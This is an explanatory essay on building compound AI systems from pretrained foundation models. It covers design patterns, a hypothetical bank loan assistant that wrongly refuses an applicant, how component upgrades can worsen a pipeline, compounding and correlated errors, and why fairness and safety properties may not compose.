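# Composing pretrained foundation models into larger systems: safety, accountability and where explanations belong

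## How are pretrained models combined into products?

A composed AI system is a product that combines at least one large pretrained model with other parts, such as a search index, a database, a filter or a second model, and the ordinary software that connects them. Examples include chat assistants that search the web and coding tools that run the programs they write. Often one company trains the model, another sells the filter, a third writes the connecting code, and the company whose name is on the product may have built none of it. This makes it hard to know whether testing the parts is enough to establish how the whole system behaves, at what level to explain that behaviour, and who is accountable for mistakes.

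The pretrained part is usually called a *foundation model*. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a common basis for more specific things. They noted that the model is only one component of an AI system, and that it is easier to reason about the social effects of a particular system with particular users than about those of a model that could be used in almost any system.

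A *component* is any part that shapes the system's behaviour: a model, a prompt (the written instructions and material given to a model), an index, a tool, a filter or the code that connects these parts. *Orchestration code* is the ordinary software that controls which component runs when, and on what input. An *interface* is the point where one component's output becomes another's input, as text, structured data or numerical vectors. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls in one run.

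Engineers mostly call these products *compound AI systems*. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as a system that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components, which can include repeated calls to a model. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) writes such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. The formula mainly names the parts, but including D is useful because two products with the same L and C can behave quite differently if their orchestration code differs.

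In an invented example, bank D wants an assistant that decides on applications for small personal loans and writes the letter to the applicant. It hires company C to build one. C combines a language model, which company A hosts and C's code calls over the internet, with a searchable index of the bank's lending policies, a score from a credit bureau, and a content filter from company B that checks each letter before it goes out. The industry commonly calls A the model's provider, C the integrator and D the deployer, though statutes define these roles in different ways.

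### Six ways of joining models

The loan assistant is mostly a *fixed chain*. C's code always follows the same order: it takes the application, fetches the score, searches the index, puts everything into a prompt, sends the prompt to A's model and hands the draft letter to B's filter. Chains can also run from model to model. In *Building effective agents*, Willison gives the example of one call that writes a document and a second that translates it. Each step passes on text, sometimes in a layout that the next step expects, and this dependence is a weak spot. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out that a prompt template relies on undeclared assumptions about the format of the output inserted into it, so if a model's output format changes, everything downstream can break even though every version number is the same. They also observe that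 a filter at the end of a chain may block a response, rewrite it or trigger another attempt, so the user may see behaviour quite unlike that of the model alone.

In *retrieval-augmented generation* the system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Most of the work happens beforehand. Software cuts the documents into passages, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers that places texts with similar content near one another), and an index stores the vectors. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q, and the index compares q with each stored vector d, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

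cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The system adds the passages with the highest cosine values, say the top five, to the prompt as text, and the language model writes its answer from that prompt. The language model's parameters do not change. Vectors pass through the interface between the embedding model and the index, and plain text passes through the next one, to the language model. The cosine measures how similar the content is and does not account for date or authority. A withdrawn lending policy and its replacement share most of their wording, so their vectors are close together, and either one may rank higher unless code filters by date. Cesarano and Monperrus stress a second hidden dependency. An index is valid only for the embedding model that produced its vectors, and no package manager checks that the two match.

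In both of these designs, a programmer has fixed the order of steps. Zaharia and colleagues ask whether the control logic should sit in ordinary code or be driven by a model. In a *tool loop*, the model drives it. The orchestration code gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that states its name, inputs and output format. The model produces a structured request, such as the name of a credit-lookup tool and an applicant number. The code then calls the outside service and adds the result to the prompt, and the model either requests another tool or finishes. ReAct, a widely used method that Chen and colleagues describe, interleaves such requests with written reasoning. Engineers call the surrounding software a *harness*, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of the model's context among its parts. In the loan assistant,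 C's code always fetches the credit score. If C had built a tool loop, the model would have chosen whether to fetch it, and two applicants with similar forms could have gone through different steps, a difference that only the trace would show.

A *router* sends each request, usually unchanged, to one of several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, GPT-5 had a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand. The main reason for routing is to save money. Zaharia and colleagues report that FrugalGPT, a router from their own research, matched the quality of the best commercial models at up to 90% lower cost, or beat them by up to 4% at equal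 cost. Those are best-case results with models that are now old, but easy questions still don't need the expensive model.

A system with a *committee and a judge* produces many answers and then selects among them. The judge may be a vote, a test that a program must pass, or another model that scores the candidates. Google's AlphaCode 2, a system for programming contests, generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, then filtered and scored them. When Google first reported Gemini's result on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it had sampled 32 answers with written reasoning per question and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it used a single answer without written reasoning. The score was 90.04%, against 83.7% for the same model with a plainer prompt and no vote. Zaharia and colleagues mention that people questioned the comparison with a single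 call to GPT-4. The criticism was fair, since one figure described a system and the other something much closer to a bare model. Often only finished answers cross the interface between the committee and the judge, so the judge has to work from what each candidate wrote.

Most of the interfaces in these designs carry text or structured data, which a person can read, though it may not explain anything. The last design passes vectors instead. To build a model that answers questions about pictures, engineers often take a pretrained image network and a pretrained language model and train a small *connector* between them. In LLaVA, an open model of this kind, the connector is little more than a matrix multiplication, h = Wv, where v is a vector from the image network, W is a matrix that training adjusts, and h is a vector in the space that the language model uses for pieces of text. BLIP-2 has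 a more elaborate connector, which uses a set of learned query vectors to compress the picture into a short, fixed-length summary. Flamingo inserts trainable layers into the language model itself, whose original parameters stay frozen. According to Chen and colleagues, the simple projection depends heavily on good training data, the compressed summary may lose spatial detail, and the inserted layers tie the two networks tightly together, which makes the image network harder to replace later. A log of h contains only numbers, so nobody could tell from reading it that the system mistook a 7 for a 1 on a scanned payslip.

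Real products mix these designs. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* reports that the vast majority of what Anthropic's staff have seen in production uses sequential, parallel or evaluator-optimizer arrangements. In an evaluator-optimizer arrangement, one call drafts and another criticises. This is one vendor's impression from dozens of teams, not a count. Zaharia and colleagues report that co-workers at the data company Databricks found in early 2024 that 60% of applications built on language models used retrieval and 30% used multi-step chains.

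### Shared protocols for tools

For some years, each connection between a model and a tool was custom-built. If m applications each need n tools, they can require m × n separate connections. If every application and tool follows one shared protocol, m + n implementations of that protocol are enough. This reduction is the argument for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented as a single open standard to replace fragmented integrations. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining MCP*, describes three exchanges in which the application requests a list of the operations a remote system offers, invokes one of them, and receives a structured answer. The messages use JSON-RPC, an older text format for calling functions on another machine.

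In December 2025, Anthropic gave up sole stewardship of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) by moving it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes the version released in July 2026 as the largest update since launch. It made the protocol stateless, so a server need not remember a client's earlier requests, and added stronger authentication and a formal policy for retiring old features. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so the number of products must be far smaller than the number of downloads, but the growth is hard to dispute.

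A protocol such as MCP governs the format of an exchange but does not ensure that the content is current. If C had put the bank's policy index behind an MCP server, the server would still have returned a withdrawn policy in a correctly formatted response.

### Why builders compose, and what the next model takes over

Cost is one reason to compose models, as the routers show. Some applications need cheaper answers than the best model can give. In others, such as legal opinions, users would gladly pay dollars for a correct answer, and a system can spend the extra money on more attempts and checks. Zaharia and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the second case, in which a model solves 30% of contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, whereas sampling many solutions and testing each might raise it to 80%.

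Builders also combine models with other components to get fresh data. A model's knowledge stops where its training data stops, and an applicant's credit bureau score may have changed last week. Permissions matter at least as much in a bank. Training gives builders no way to keep one customer's file out of the answer to another customer's question, so builders who need access rules put the files in a store outside the model and use code to control what is fetched. Another reason is specialisation. In AlphaGeometry, a system for olympiad geometry, a language model suggested constructions and a symbolic engine worked out what followed from them, because each was good at what the other did badly. Builders also add components for control, since training can influence a model but can hardly guarantee that it will never write a certain kind of sentence, while a filter can at least check the output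 for one.

*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a trend in the opposite direction, however, in which techniques that begin as arrangements around a model tend to be built into later models. In its clearest example, users and integrators first wrote prompts telling models to reason step by step. OpenAI's o1 then learned to do this through reinforcement learning and needed no such prompt. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network for both and beat the earlier system 100 games to 0. Retrieval has also been partly built into models. A research model called OneGen searches and writes using one set of internal representations, though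 Schiestle and Imbrie found no sign yet of wide adoption.

To tell when a component has become part of a model, we need to distinguish models from systems, and the most usable distinction proposed so far depends on training. In a model, the parts exchange internal representations that were learned together in a single training routine. In a compound system, at least one transformation of the data happens outside that routine. By this test, even a template that rewrites the user's question before it reaches the model makes a compound system, so nearly every product is one. The test also settles the old dispute over whether GPT-4 was one model or eight, since it was one if the part that selected among the "experts" was trained together with them. Trained connectors are harder to classify. BLIP-2 joins a separately trained image network and language model through a bridge trained afterwards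 to suit both, so it could count as either. AlphaGo Zero is also a mixed case, because it combined a single network with a hand-written tree search.

In commercial products, the division of work between a model and the system around it keeps changing. Anthropic warns in its guide to harnesses that they encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, so engineers added code that reset the context. The assumption behind that code no longer held for Claude Opus 4.5. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it planned to merge the router and the models behind it into a single model. But OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) still offers builders a choice of models and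 advises them to match the model to the workload.

Models will probably keep absorbing skills, such as reasoning, planning and deciding when to search, but mostly not things that aren't skills. Training can't give a model next week's credit score or next month's lending policy, and a check by an outside party no longer serves its purpose once it becomes part of what it checks. Absorption also leaves everyone downstream with less visibility and control. When step-by-step reasoning was set up in a prompt, the integrator wrote that prompt and could log and edit it. In o1, the provider hides the reasoning and controls it.

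### The refused loan

In the invented bank example, D changes its lending policy in January, reducing the required time in the same job from two years to one. D's document store keeps the old version with a field that marks it as withdrawn. When C rebuilds the index in March, the new build drops that field, so both versions are searchable and nothing marks the old one as withdrawn. An applicant who has held her job for eighteen months then asks for a loan. The bureau returns a good score, but the index returns the two-year rule. A's model applies that rule correctly and drafts a polite refusal. B's filter checks only for abusive or prohibited language, so it lets the refusal through, and the bank denies a loan that its current policy allows.

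Nothing crashed in the applicant's run. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a similar failure without obvious errors. When someone rebuilds an index with a different embedding model, the system still returns plausible results, and the dashboards for speed and error rates look healthy. A trace of the applicant's run would contain the two-year rule word for word, but not the one-year rule, because the search never returned it. The trace might well also omit which build of the index was in use, because mainstream serving software does not tag responses with that information.

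How the companies divided the work determines who could have noticed the problem and who could have fixed it. In this invented case, they divided the work as follows.

| Component | Who supplies it | Who sees what | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | A | A sees the inside; C sees prompts and replies | A; C can only switch to a version or model on offer |
| Prompts and orchestration code | C | C sees everything; D sees the finished product | C |
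| Lending policies | D | D and C see the full text | D |
| Retrieval index | C, from D's documents | C sees the build and the search results; D sees neither | C |
| Credit score | Credit bureau | The bureau sees the data and the formula; C and D see the number | The bureau |
| Content filter | B | B sees the inside; C sees each verdict | B; C can adjust the strictness setting |

The applicant, who is not in the table, sees only the letter. D owes her an answer and wrote the correct policy, but it cannot see the index that failed to return that policy. C can restore last month's index in an afternoon, but if an update to A's model had caused the fault, C might have had no earlier version to restore. Cesarano and Monperrus emphasise this difference, citing a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. They slightly overstate the problem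 when they write that no version selector exists, because large providers do sell dated versions of their models, though the provider decides how long each stays on sale.

The table also leaves out most of the software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, enough to gather data, train a model and run it in a product. They found that those projects depend on 11,508 further packages, and that the projects and packages together contain about 392 million lines of code. A bank that rents the model for its assistant would run only part of that software on its own machines. The rest runs at A, B and the bureau, where neither C nor D can inspect it.

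## Why can better components make a worse system?

Engineers can usually judge a part of an ordinary program by itself because it has a *specification*, which states which outputs are correct for a given input. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of tax software. One component calculates adjusted gross income, another calculates deductions, and another writes the return. Each output is either right or wrong for the input that component received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies in the income component. Fixing it may expose a bug elsewhere that the first bug had been hiding, but an engineer can find that bug in the same way.

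Nobody can write down a comparable rule for what makes the caption of a photograph correct, which is why engineers train a model on examples. They can only measure how often the model does well on a sample of test cases. From a score of 95%, they can't tell which inputs will fail, or what will happen when the input comes from another model that makes its own mistakes, so they can't combine two scores the way they can combine two specifications. Kästner and colleagues concede that this difference is one of degree. Most real software has informal documentation at best, but its engineers could in principle write the missing specification if a dispute arose. The invented loan assistant has both kinds of component. Anyone can check the rule about one year in the same job, but no such rule determines which passages of a policy manual are relevant to an application.

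### A blender on a cake

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) studied a captioning system with three learned components in a chain. A detector takes the picture and lists words from a vocabulary of 1,000, each with a confidence score. A language model, much simpler than today's, turns the words into 500 likely sentences without access to the picture. A ranker then compares the sentences with the picture and picks one.

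For one photograph with no blender in it, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57. The language model used the word in an odd sentence but placed 107 others higher. The ranker then chose that sentence despite the weak evidence for a blender. Better output from any of the three components might have prevented the caption, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

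Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses. The caption put the bear on top of a nonexistent computer. When the researchers corrected the detector's list, removing "computer" and giving full confidence to everything present, the caption got worse, describing a person in glasses holding the bear. This was probably because full confidence in "glasses" favoured sentences that mentioned them, and the language model rated a person in glasses as far more plausible than a bear in glasses. Nushi and colleagues call this a *non-monotonic error*, meaning that correcting one component lowers the quality of the final output.

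To find out how much each component mattered, the researchers needed better versions that nobody had built, so they paid crowdworkers to simulate them. Workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed implausible or clumsy sentences, and chose the best of the ranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the chain, ran the remaining components, and had workers rate the result. They used 1,000 images, and the full set of fixes cost $1,850.

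| Simulated fix | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Most fixes helped, and improving the ranker helped more than improving the detector, contrary to what the system's designers had assumed. Correcting activities alone lowered the score, and correcting both objects and activities did slightly worse than correcting objects alone. The differences were seven and eleven images in a thousand, so they could be noise. But the mechanism does appear in individual captions, where the language model could produce phrases such as "A woman holding an office" even with the right verbs. Non-monotonic errors damaged particular captions much more than they moved the average, so the small average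 effect would not be reassuring in a product where each output decides somebody's loan.

### Why retraining may not help

Nushi and colleagues changed one component and left the later ones as they were. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that the harm can remain even after retraining the later components on the improved input. They define a *self-defeating improvement* as an update that makes a model better on its own test but makes a later model worse, even after retraining.

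Suppose an upstream model v feeds a downstream model w. Let w\* be the best possible predictor for the downstream task, w† the best that anyone could build on v's outputs, and w†ₕ the best of the type that the engineers actually use, such as linear classifiers. With L for the expected loss on the downstream task,

L(w∘v) − L(w\*) = [L(w†∘v) − L(w\*)] + [L(w†ₕ∘v) − L(w†∘v)] + [L(w∘v) − L(w†ₕ∘v)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. It helps show where a better v can make the system worse, since any of the brackets can grow.

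The first bracket is the *upstream error*, the loss that occurs because v's outputs lack something the later task needs. A model that separates cats from dogs may improve by representing all dogs alike, but then its outputs are useless to a model that has to tell breeds apart. The second is the *downstream approximation error*, which grows if v's better outputs need a more complicated rule than w can express, for example when a straight line no longer separates two classes. The last is the *downstream estimation error*, which grows if a suitable rule exists but w has too few training examples to find it. Retraining w can reduce only this last bracket.

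Improving one component can also make a system worse when a downstream model uses two upstream models. If the upstream models' errors happen to cancel out, correcting one model's errors leaves the other's with nothing to offset them. And if one model improves by becoming just like the other, the downstream model no longer gets different information from each.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a vision system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimates depth from a pair of cameras, and its output feeds a car detector and a pedestrian detector. The model works out depth from *disparity*, the shift of a point between the two images, which is large for near objects and small for distant ones. The researchers trained a baseline model to minimise errors in depth and a replacement to minimise errors in disparity. The replacement had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 against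 1.28.

After the detectors were retrained on the new output, average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects in the right place, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for cars with one detector design and from 33.64 to 32.78 with a second. For pedestrians, it fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the first design and hardly changed with the second (43.02 to 43.10).

The replacement was better only within 20 metres. Beyond that, where most cars are, its error was about 1.2, against 1.1 for the baseline. Distance alone doesn't explain the pedestrian result, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. But the training data also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and this probably made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues dropped distant pedestrians from the training data, the better depth model did lead to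 better detection, at 34.20 against 30.53 with the first design and 46.14 against 44.10 with the second. With the first design, this only returned the score to roughly where it had started.

In the car example, the replacement was better only on a badly chosen measure. But whoever supplies a component has to choose some measure, often without knowing what customers will do with the output. Upgrades of foundation models raise the same difficulty. In *FinChart-Bench* (2025), a test of reading financial charts, Llama 4 averaged 69.89% against 44.65% for the older Llama 3.2, but it scored lower on multiple-choice questions, at 59.70% against 64.00%. A product that relied on answering multiple-choice questions about charts could have got worse with the upgrade.

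### Measurements on language-model pipelines

The captioning and driving systems used small models trained for one job, so their results are weak evidence about products built on today's foundation models. But the same mechanisms appear in newer pipelines.

When retrieval improves, the mistakes that remain can be worse. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a question and an irrelevant passage, with instructions to abstain if the passage didn't contain the answer. They measured how distracting the passage was by the probability that the model answered anyway. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those lower down, and adding a reranker (a second model that reorders the results) made the top ones more distracting still. An irrelevant passage that a better search tool ranks highly is also more likely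 to mislead the model that reads it. The study's scores cover only irrelevant passages. A better search tool also finds more of the right ones, so it may well improve the system overall. But the errors that remain are harder to notice, as with the bank's withdrawn two-year rule.

Retrieval has a mismatch like the one in the depth experiment, because search tools usually score passages one at a time, whereas the language model answers from the whole set. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, 2026) used invented facts so that the model could not answer from memory. Duplicates and paraphrases of a passage did not significantly improve answers, but passages from diverse genres, such as news and blogs, improved correctness by 17% to 47%. A search tool that got better at scoring single passages could therefore fill the prompt with near-copies and barely improve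 the answers.

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy chains of model calls lose at the interfaces between stages. They split maths problems across several calls to the same model and ran each chain in two versions. In one, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's message, and in the other it also saw the original problem. In the worst case, Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second, while a single call to the same model solved 79.5%. The researchers had planted no fault. The first stage listed the quantities, as its prompt instructed, but left out the relationships between them. In a shorter chain, adding an instruction to keep those relationships cut the same model's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0.

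They also found that repairing one stage of a chain could make the final answers worse. In chains that lost information midway, they showed the original problem to just one stage. Showing it to the stage before the loss gave worse final answers than no repair for all seven models on one benchmark and three of seven on another. Showing it to the stage after the loss worked better for every model on both. The models were open and had 1 to 24 billion parameters. Scores fell less on the one non-mathematical task the researchers could measure cleanly, but the three newest models they tested still lost between 10 and 37 points.

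Component quality is still a useful guide in general. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, relied on the idea that a system usually improves when each step uses the model that does that step best. Their method raised accuracy by 5% to 70% over using one model throughout. In a toy task of finding an entry in a table and then solving it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the entry and Gemini 1.5 Pro always solved it, so the pair made no mistakes although each did poorly alone. Their proof assumes that a better model at one step never harms another step, which they acknowledge does not always hold. Improving a component will therefore probably help, but only running the whole system can confirm that it did.

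### Multiplying the steps

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the result, the chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. Ten steps at 95% succeed together about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and ten at 99% about 90% (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length H at which the chance of success drops to s:

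H = ln s / ln p

A chain has even odds of completing every step correctly at a length of about 14 steps if each step succeeds 95% of the time, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. On this estimate, a slightly better component makes a far better system, and the benefit grows with the length of the chain.

The formula for compounding errors can be made to fit almost any disappointing result by adjusting the assumed accuracy per step. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that a tool-using agent for code-analysis questions produced the right result 25.0% of the time, against 58.3% for a simpler design. It suggests that errors compounded, since 90% accuracy over an average of 4.8 steps would leave roughly 59%. But the experiment did not isolate that cause, and compounding alone would produce the 25% result only if accuracy per step were about 75%.

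The weakest assumption is that the steps fail independently. A chain of ten steps, each 95% accurate, succeeds 95% of the time if all the steps fail on the same hard inputs, but only 50% of the time if no two steps fail on the same input. The steps' accuracies alone don't determine where the chain's success rate falls in that range.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) checked the estimate in *APIFlow-Bench*, which sets similar subtasks both singly and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20 if failures are independent, but it passed 72.7% of the chains of 20. Across 19 models, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%, after the researchers excluded two simulated services whose longest chains no model passed. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final answer and the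 earlier steps that later ones depend on. The researchers attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that handles the early parts of a service tends to handle the later ones. They don't say how much each contributes, so the 33-point gap is an upper limit on the effect of correlation.

An error can also make later errors more likely, which lowers the estimate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, argues that the chance of an error-free run falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. Sinha and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving models a list of words with numbers attached and asking them to keep a running total, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below half within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the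 history, models made more mistakes later. Larger models were also affected, but models that reason before answering mostly were not, so the effect probably matters less in products built on the latest models.

Correlated errors help when models work in a chain but hurt when models vote or check each other's work. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 0.1% of errors get past all three, but if they miss the same errors, the second and third add nothing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, as do models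 from the same developer. Upgrading a checker can therefore weaken the check if the new model shares more mistakes with the model it checks. At company C, a second model given the refusal letter and the same two-year rule would most likely have approved the letter.

Self-correction raises the estimated chance that a long run survives. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, while a contaminated run fails permanently with probability 0.05 or recovers with probability r. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without recovery, compared with about 60% when r = 0.25. The parameters are illustrative, but the example shows that catching errors can matter as much as avoiding them.

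Real agents miss many chances to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the trace contradicted the mistake while there was still time to correct it, but in 88% of these cases the agents did nothing. Because the sample leaves out every run that recovered, these figures can't be used to estimate r.

Builders can also lower the error rate by designing the chain differently. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a system must make fewer than one uncorrected error in about 1.4 million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a million-step run with no uncorrected errors. The system split the task into the smallest possible steps so that each call could focus on one. But splitting reduced accuracy in the chains that Bu and colleagues tested. Whether it helps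 may depend on whether each step receives everything it needs.

### Old remedies, and what to blame

Kästner and colleagues doubt that any of this is fundamentally new. By the 1990s, telephone engineers had run into *feature interaction*, in which components that work separately behave unexpectedly together. When a line was busy, for instance, call forwarding and call waiting were both meant to handle the same incoming call. Engineers learned to test assembled systems, isolate components and build in default rules for conflicts. One such rule is that a car given several suggested speeds always takes the lowest.

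The problem is old, as Kästner and colleagues say, but of the three remedies considered here, only testing the assembled system would have prevented the wrong refusal in the loan example. C would have found the error if it had run an invented applicant with eighteen months in her job through the assistant after the March rebuild. But C would have to repeat such tests after every change to any component, including A's model, and without a full specification it has to guess which cases to try. Isolation would not have helped, because the withdrawn rule arrived through the channel meant for policies. A default rule that sends conflicting policies to a person would not have helped either, because the search returned only one of the two versions.

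When a system produces a bad output, it can be more useful to ask which task failed than which component did. Engineers tend to ask whether the prompt, the tool or the model was at fault, but often there is no answer, because either a clearer prompt or a stronger model might have prevented the failure. They can instead divide the system into tasks, each with a kind of input, a desired output and a test of whether the output is good. The loan assistant's tasks would be to find the policy in force, apply it to the applicant and write the letter. It failed at the first task, and blaming the prompt would have sent C's engineers to the wrong place. Dividing by task also restores something like a specification, so engineers can replace the components that perform a task as long as the output still passes the test.

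However, the replacement depth model also passed its test. Passing a test for one task protects the rest of the system only if the test measures what later tasks need, and engineers often learn what that is by running the whole system. Knowing which task failed also isn't enough to know what to repair. Someone at C would still have to discover that the March build had dropped the field marking old policies as withdrawn.

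## If every component is safe, is the system safe?

Correcting one component can make a system's output less accurate, but safety may not work the same way. Many safety properties are limits, such as never disclosing a customer's data or never treating two similar applicants very differently. Whether a system stays within a limit when all its components do depends on the property.

For one kind of privacy, the answer is known exactly. A computation is *differentially private* if changing one person's record hardly changes the chance of any result. More precisely, a randomised computation M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

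Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S]

With a small ε, someone who sees the result learns very little about any one person. Suppose bank D publishes two such statistics about its borrowers, with losses ε₁ and ε₂ and separate randomness. The two factors multiply, and since e^ε₁ · e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂), the pair has a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This rule is called *basic composition*. Two statistics with a loss of 0.5 each have a combined loss of at most 1.0, so the bank can set a limit in advance and stop publishing when the total reaches it. The pair may be less private than either statistic alone, but the bank can bound the combined loss without analyzing the pair.

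### Fair components, unfair system

Fairness has no such rule. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) starts from *individual fairness*, the idea that similar people should have similar chances. For a yes-or-no decision, let p_u be the chance that person u gets a yes, and let D(u, v) measure, from 0 to 1, how much u and v differ for the task. A classifier is fair if |p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v) for every pair of people.

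Suppose two lenders decide independently and an applicant needs only one loan. Applicant u has a 10% chance with each lender, v has a 20% chance with each, and D(u, v) is 0.1, so both lenders are just within the limit. The chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9² = 19% for u and 1 − 0.8² = 36% for v. The gap is now 17 points, so the two lenders together fail a standard that each of them meets. In general, the gap after two such decisions is

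(p_v − p_u)(2 − p_u − p_v)

It grows if the two chances add up to less than 1 and shrinks if they add up to more. Somewhat reassuringly, Dwork and Ilvento prove that a fair system that already gives everyone at least an even chance of a yes stays fair when another fair classifier that does the same is added.

The pattern reverses when an applicant has to pass both checks. If two similar applicants have 80% and 90% chances of passing each check, their chances of passing both are 64% and 81%, so a series of lenient and individually fair checks can treat similar people quite differently.

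Fair classifiers can also interfere with each other when they perform different tasks. In Dwork and Ilvento's main example, two online advertisers compete for one space on a page. Suppose two people, u and v, are equally suited to a job, and the employer bids to advertise to each of them 80% of the time. A seller of household goods, who always outbids the employer, bids for u 50% of the time and for v 10% of the time, because u is more likely to buy. Then u sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, and v with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Each advertiser acted fairly by the standards of its own task. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, outside trivial cases, fair classifiers for any two tasks can conflict in this way, whatever rule settles the competition. They propose picking one of the tasks at random and running only that task's classifier. This restores fairness without the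 advertisers having to coordinate, but fewer people see an advertisement.

Comparing averages between groups can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of approval, while half of group A has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to be approved. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies twice and needs one success, the averages become 93.75% for B and 87.5% for A. The groups would now fail a test of equal averages, although everyone's chances have moved closer together. A real problem can be missed if the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women in general. The totals for men and women may then match while mothers, whom the seller of household goods values most, still rarely see the advertisement. The whole system therefore has to be measured, but a measure that worked for one classifier may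 no longer mean much.

### Two harmless abilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a similar result for dangerous abilities, without probabilities. Spera describes a system by its *capabilities*, or what it can do, such as searching for flights or querying a database. A rule (S, T) makes the capabilities in T available only once the system has all those in S. Using a capability does not use it up.

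The *closure* of a starting set A, written cl(A), contains everything the system can eventually reach. The computation starts with A, fires every rule whose preconditions are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. In Spera's travel example, a system that starts with only the ability to interpret a request and look up the user's profile ends up with all twelve capabilities on the list. The last is a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote together.

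Now let F be a set of forbidden capabilities, and call A safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F. The theorem states that two sets can each be safe while their union is not. The proof is one example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. The only rule is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}), and f is forbidden. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

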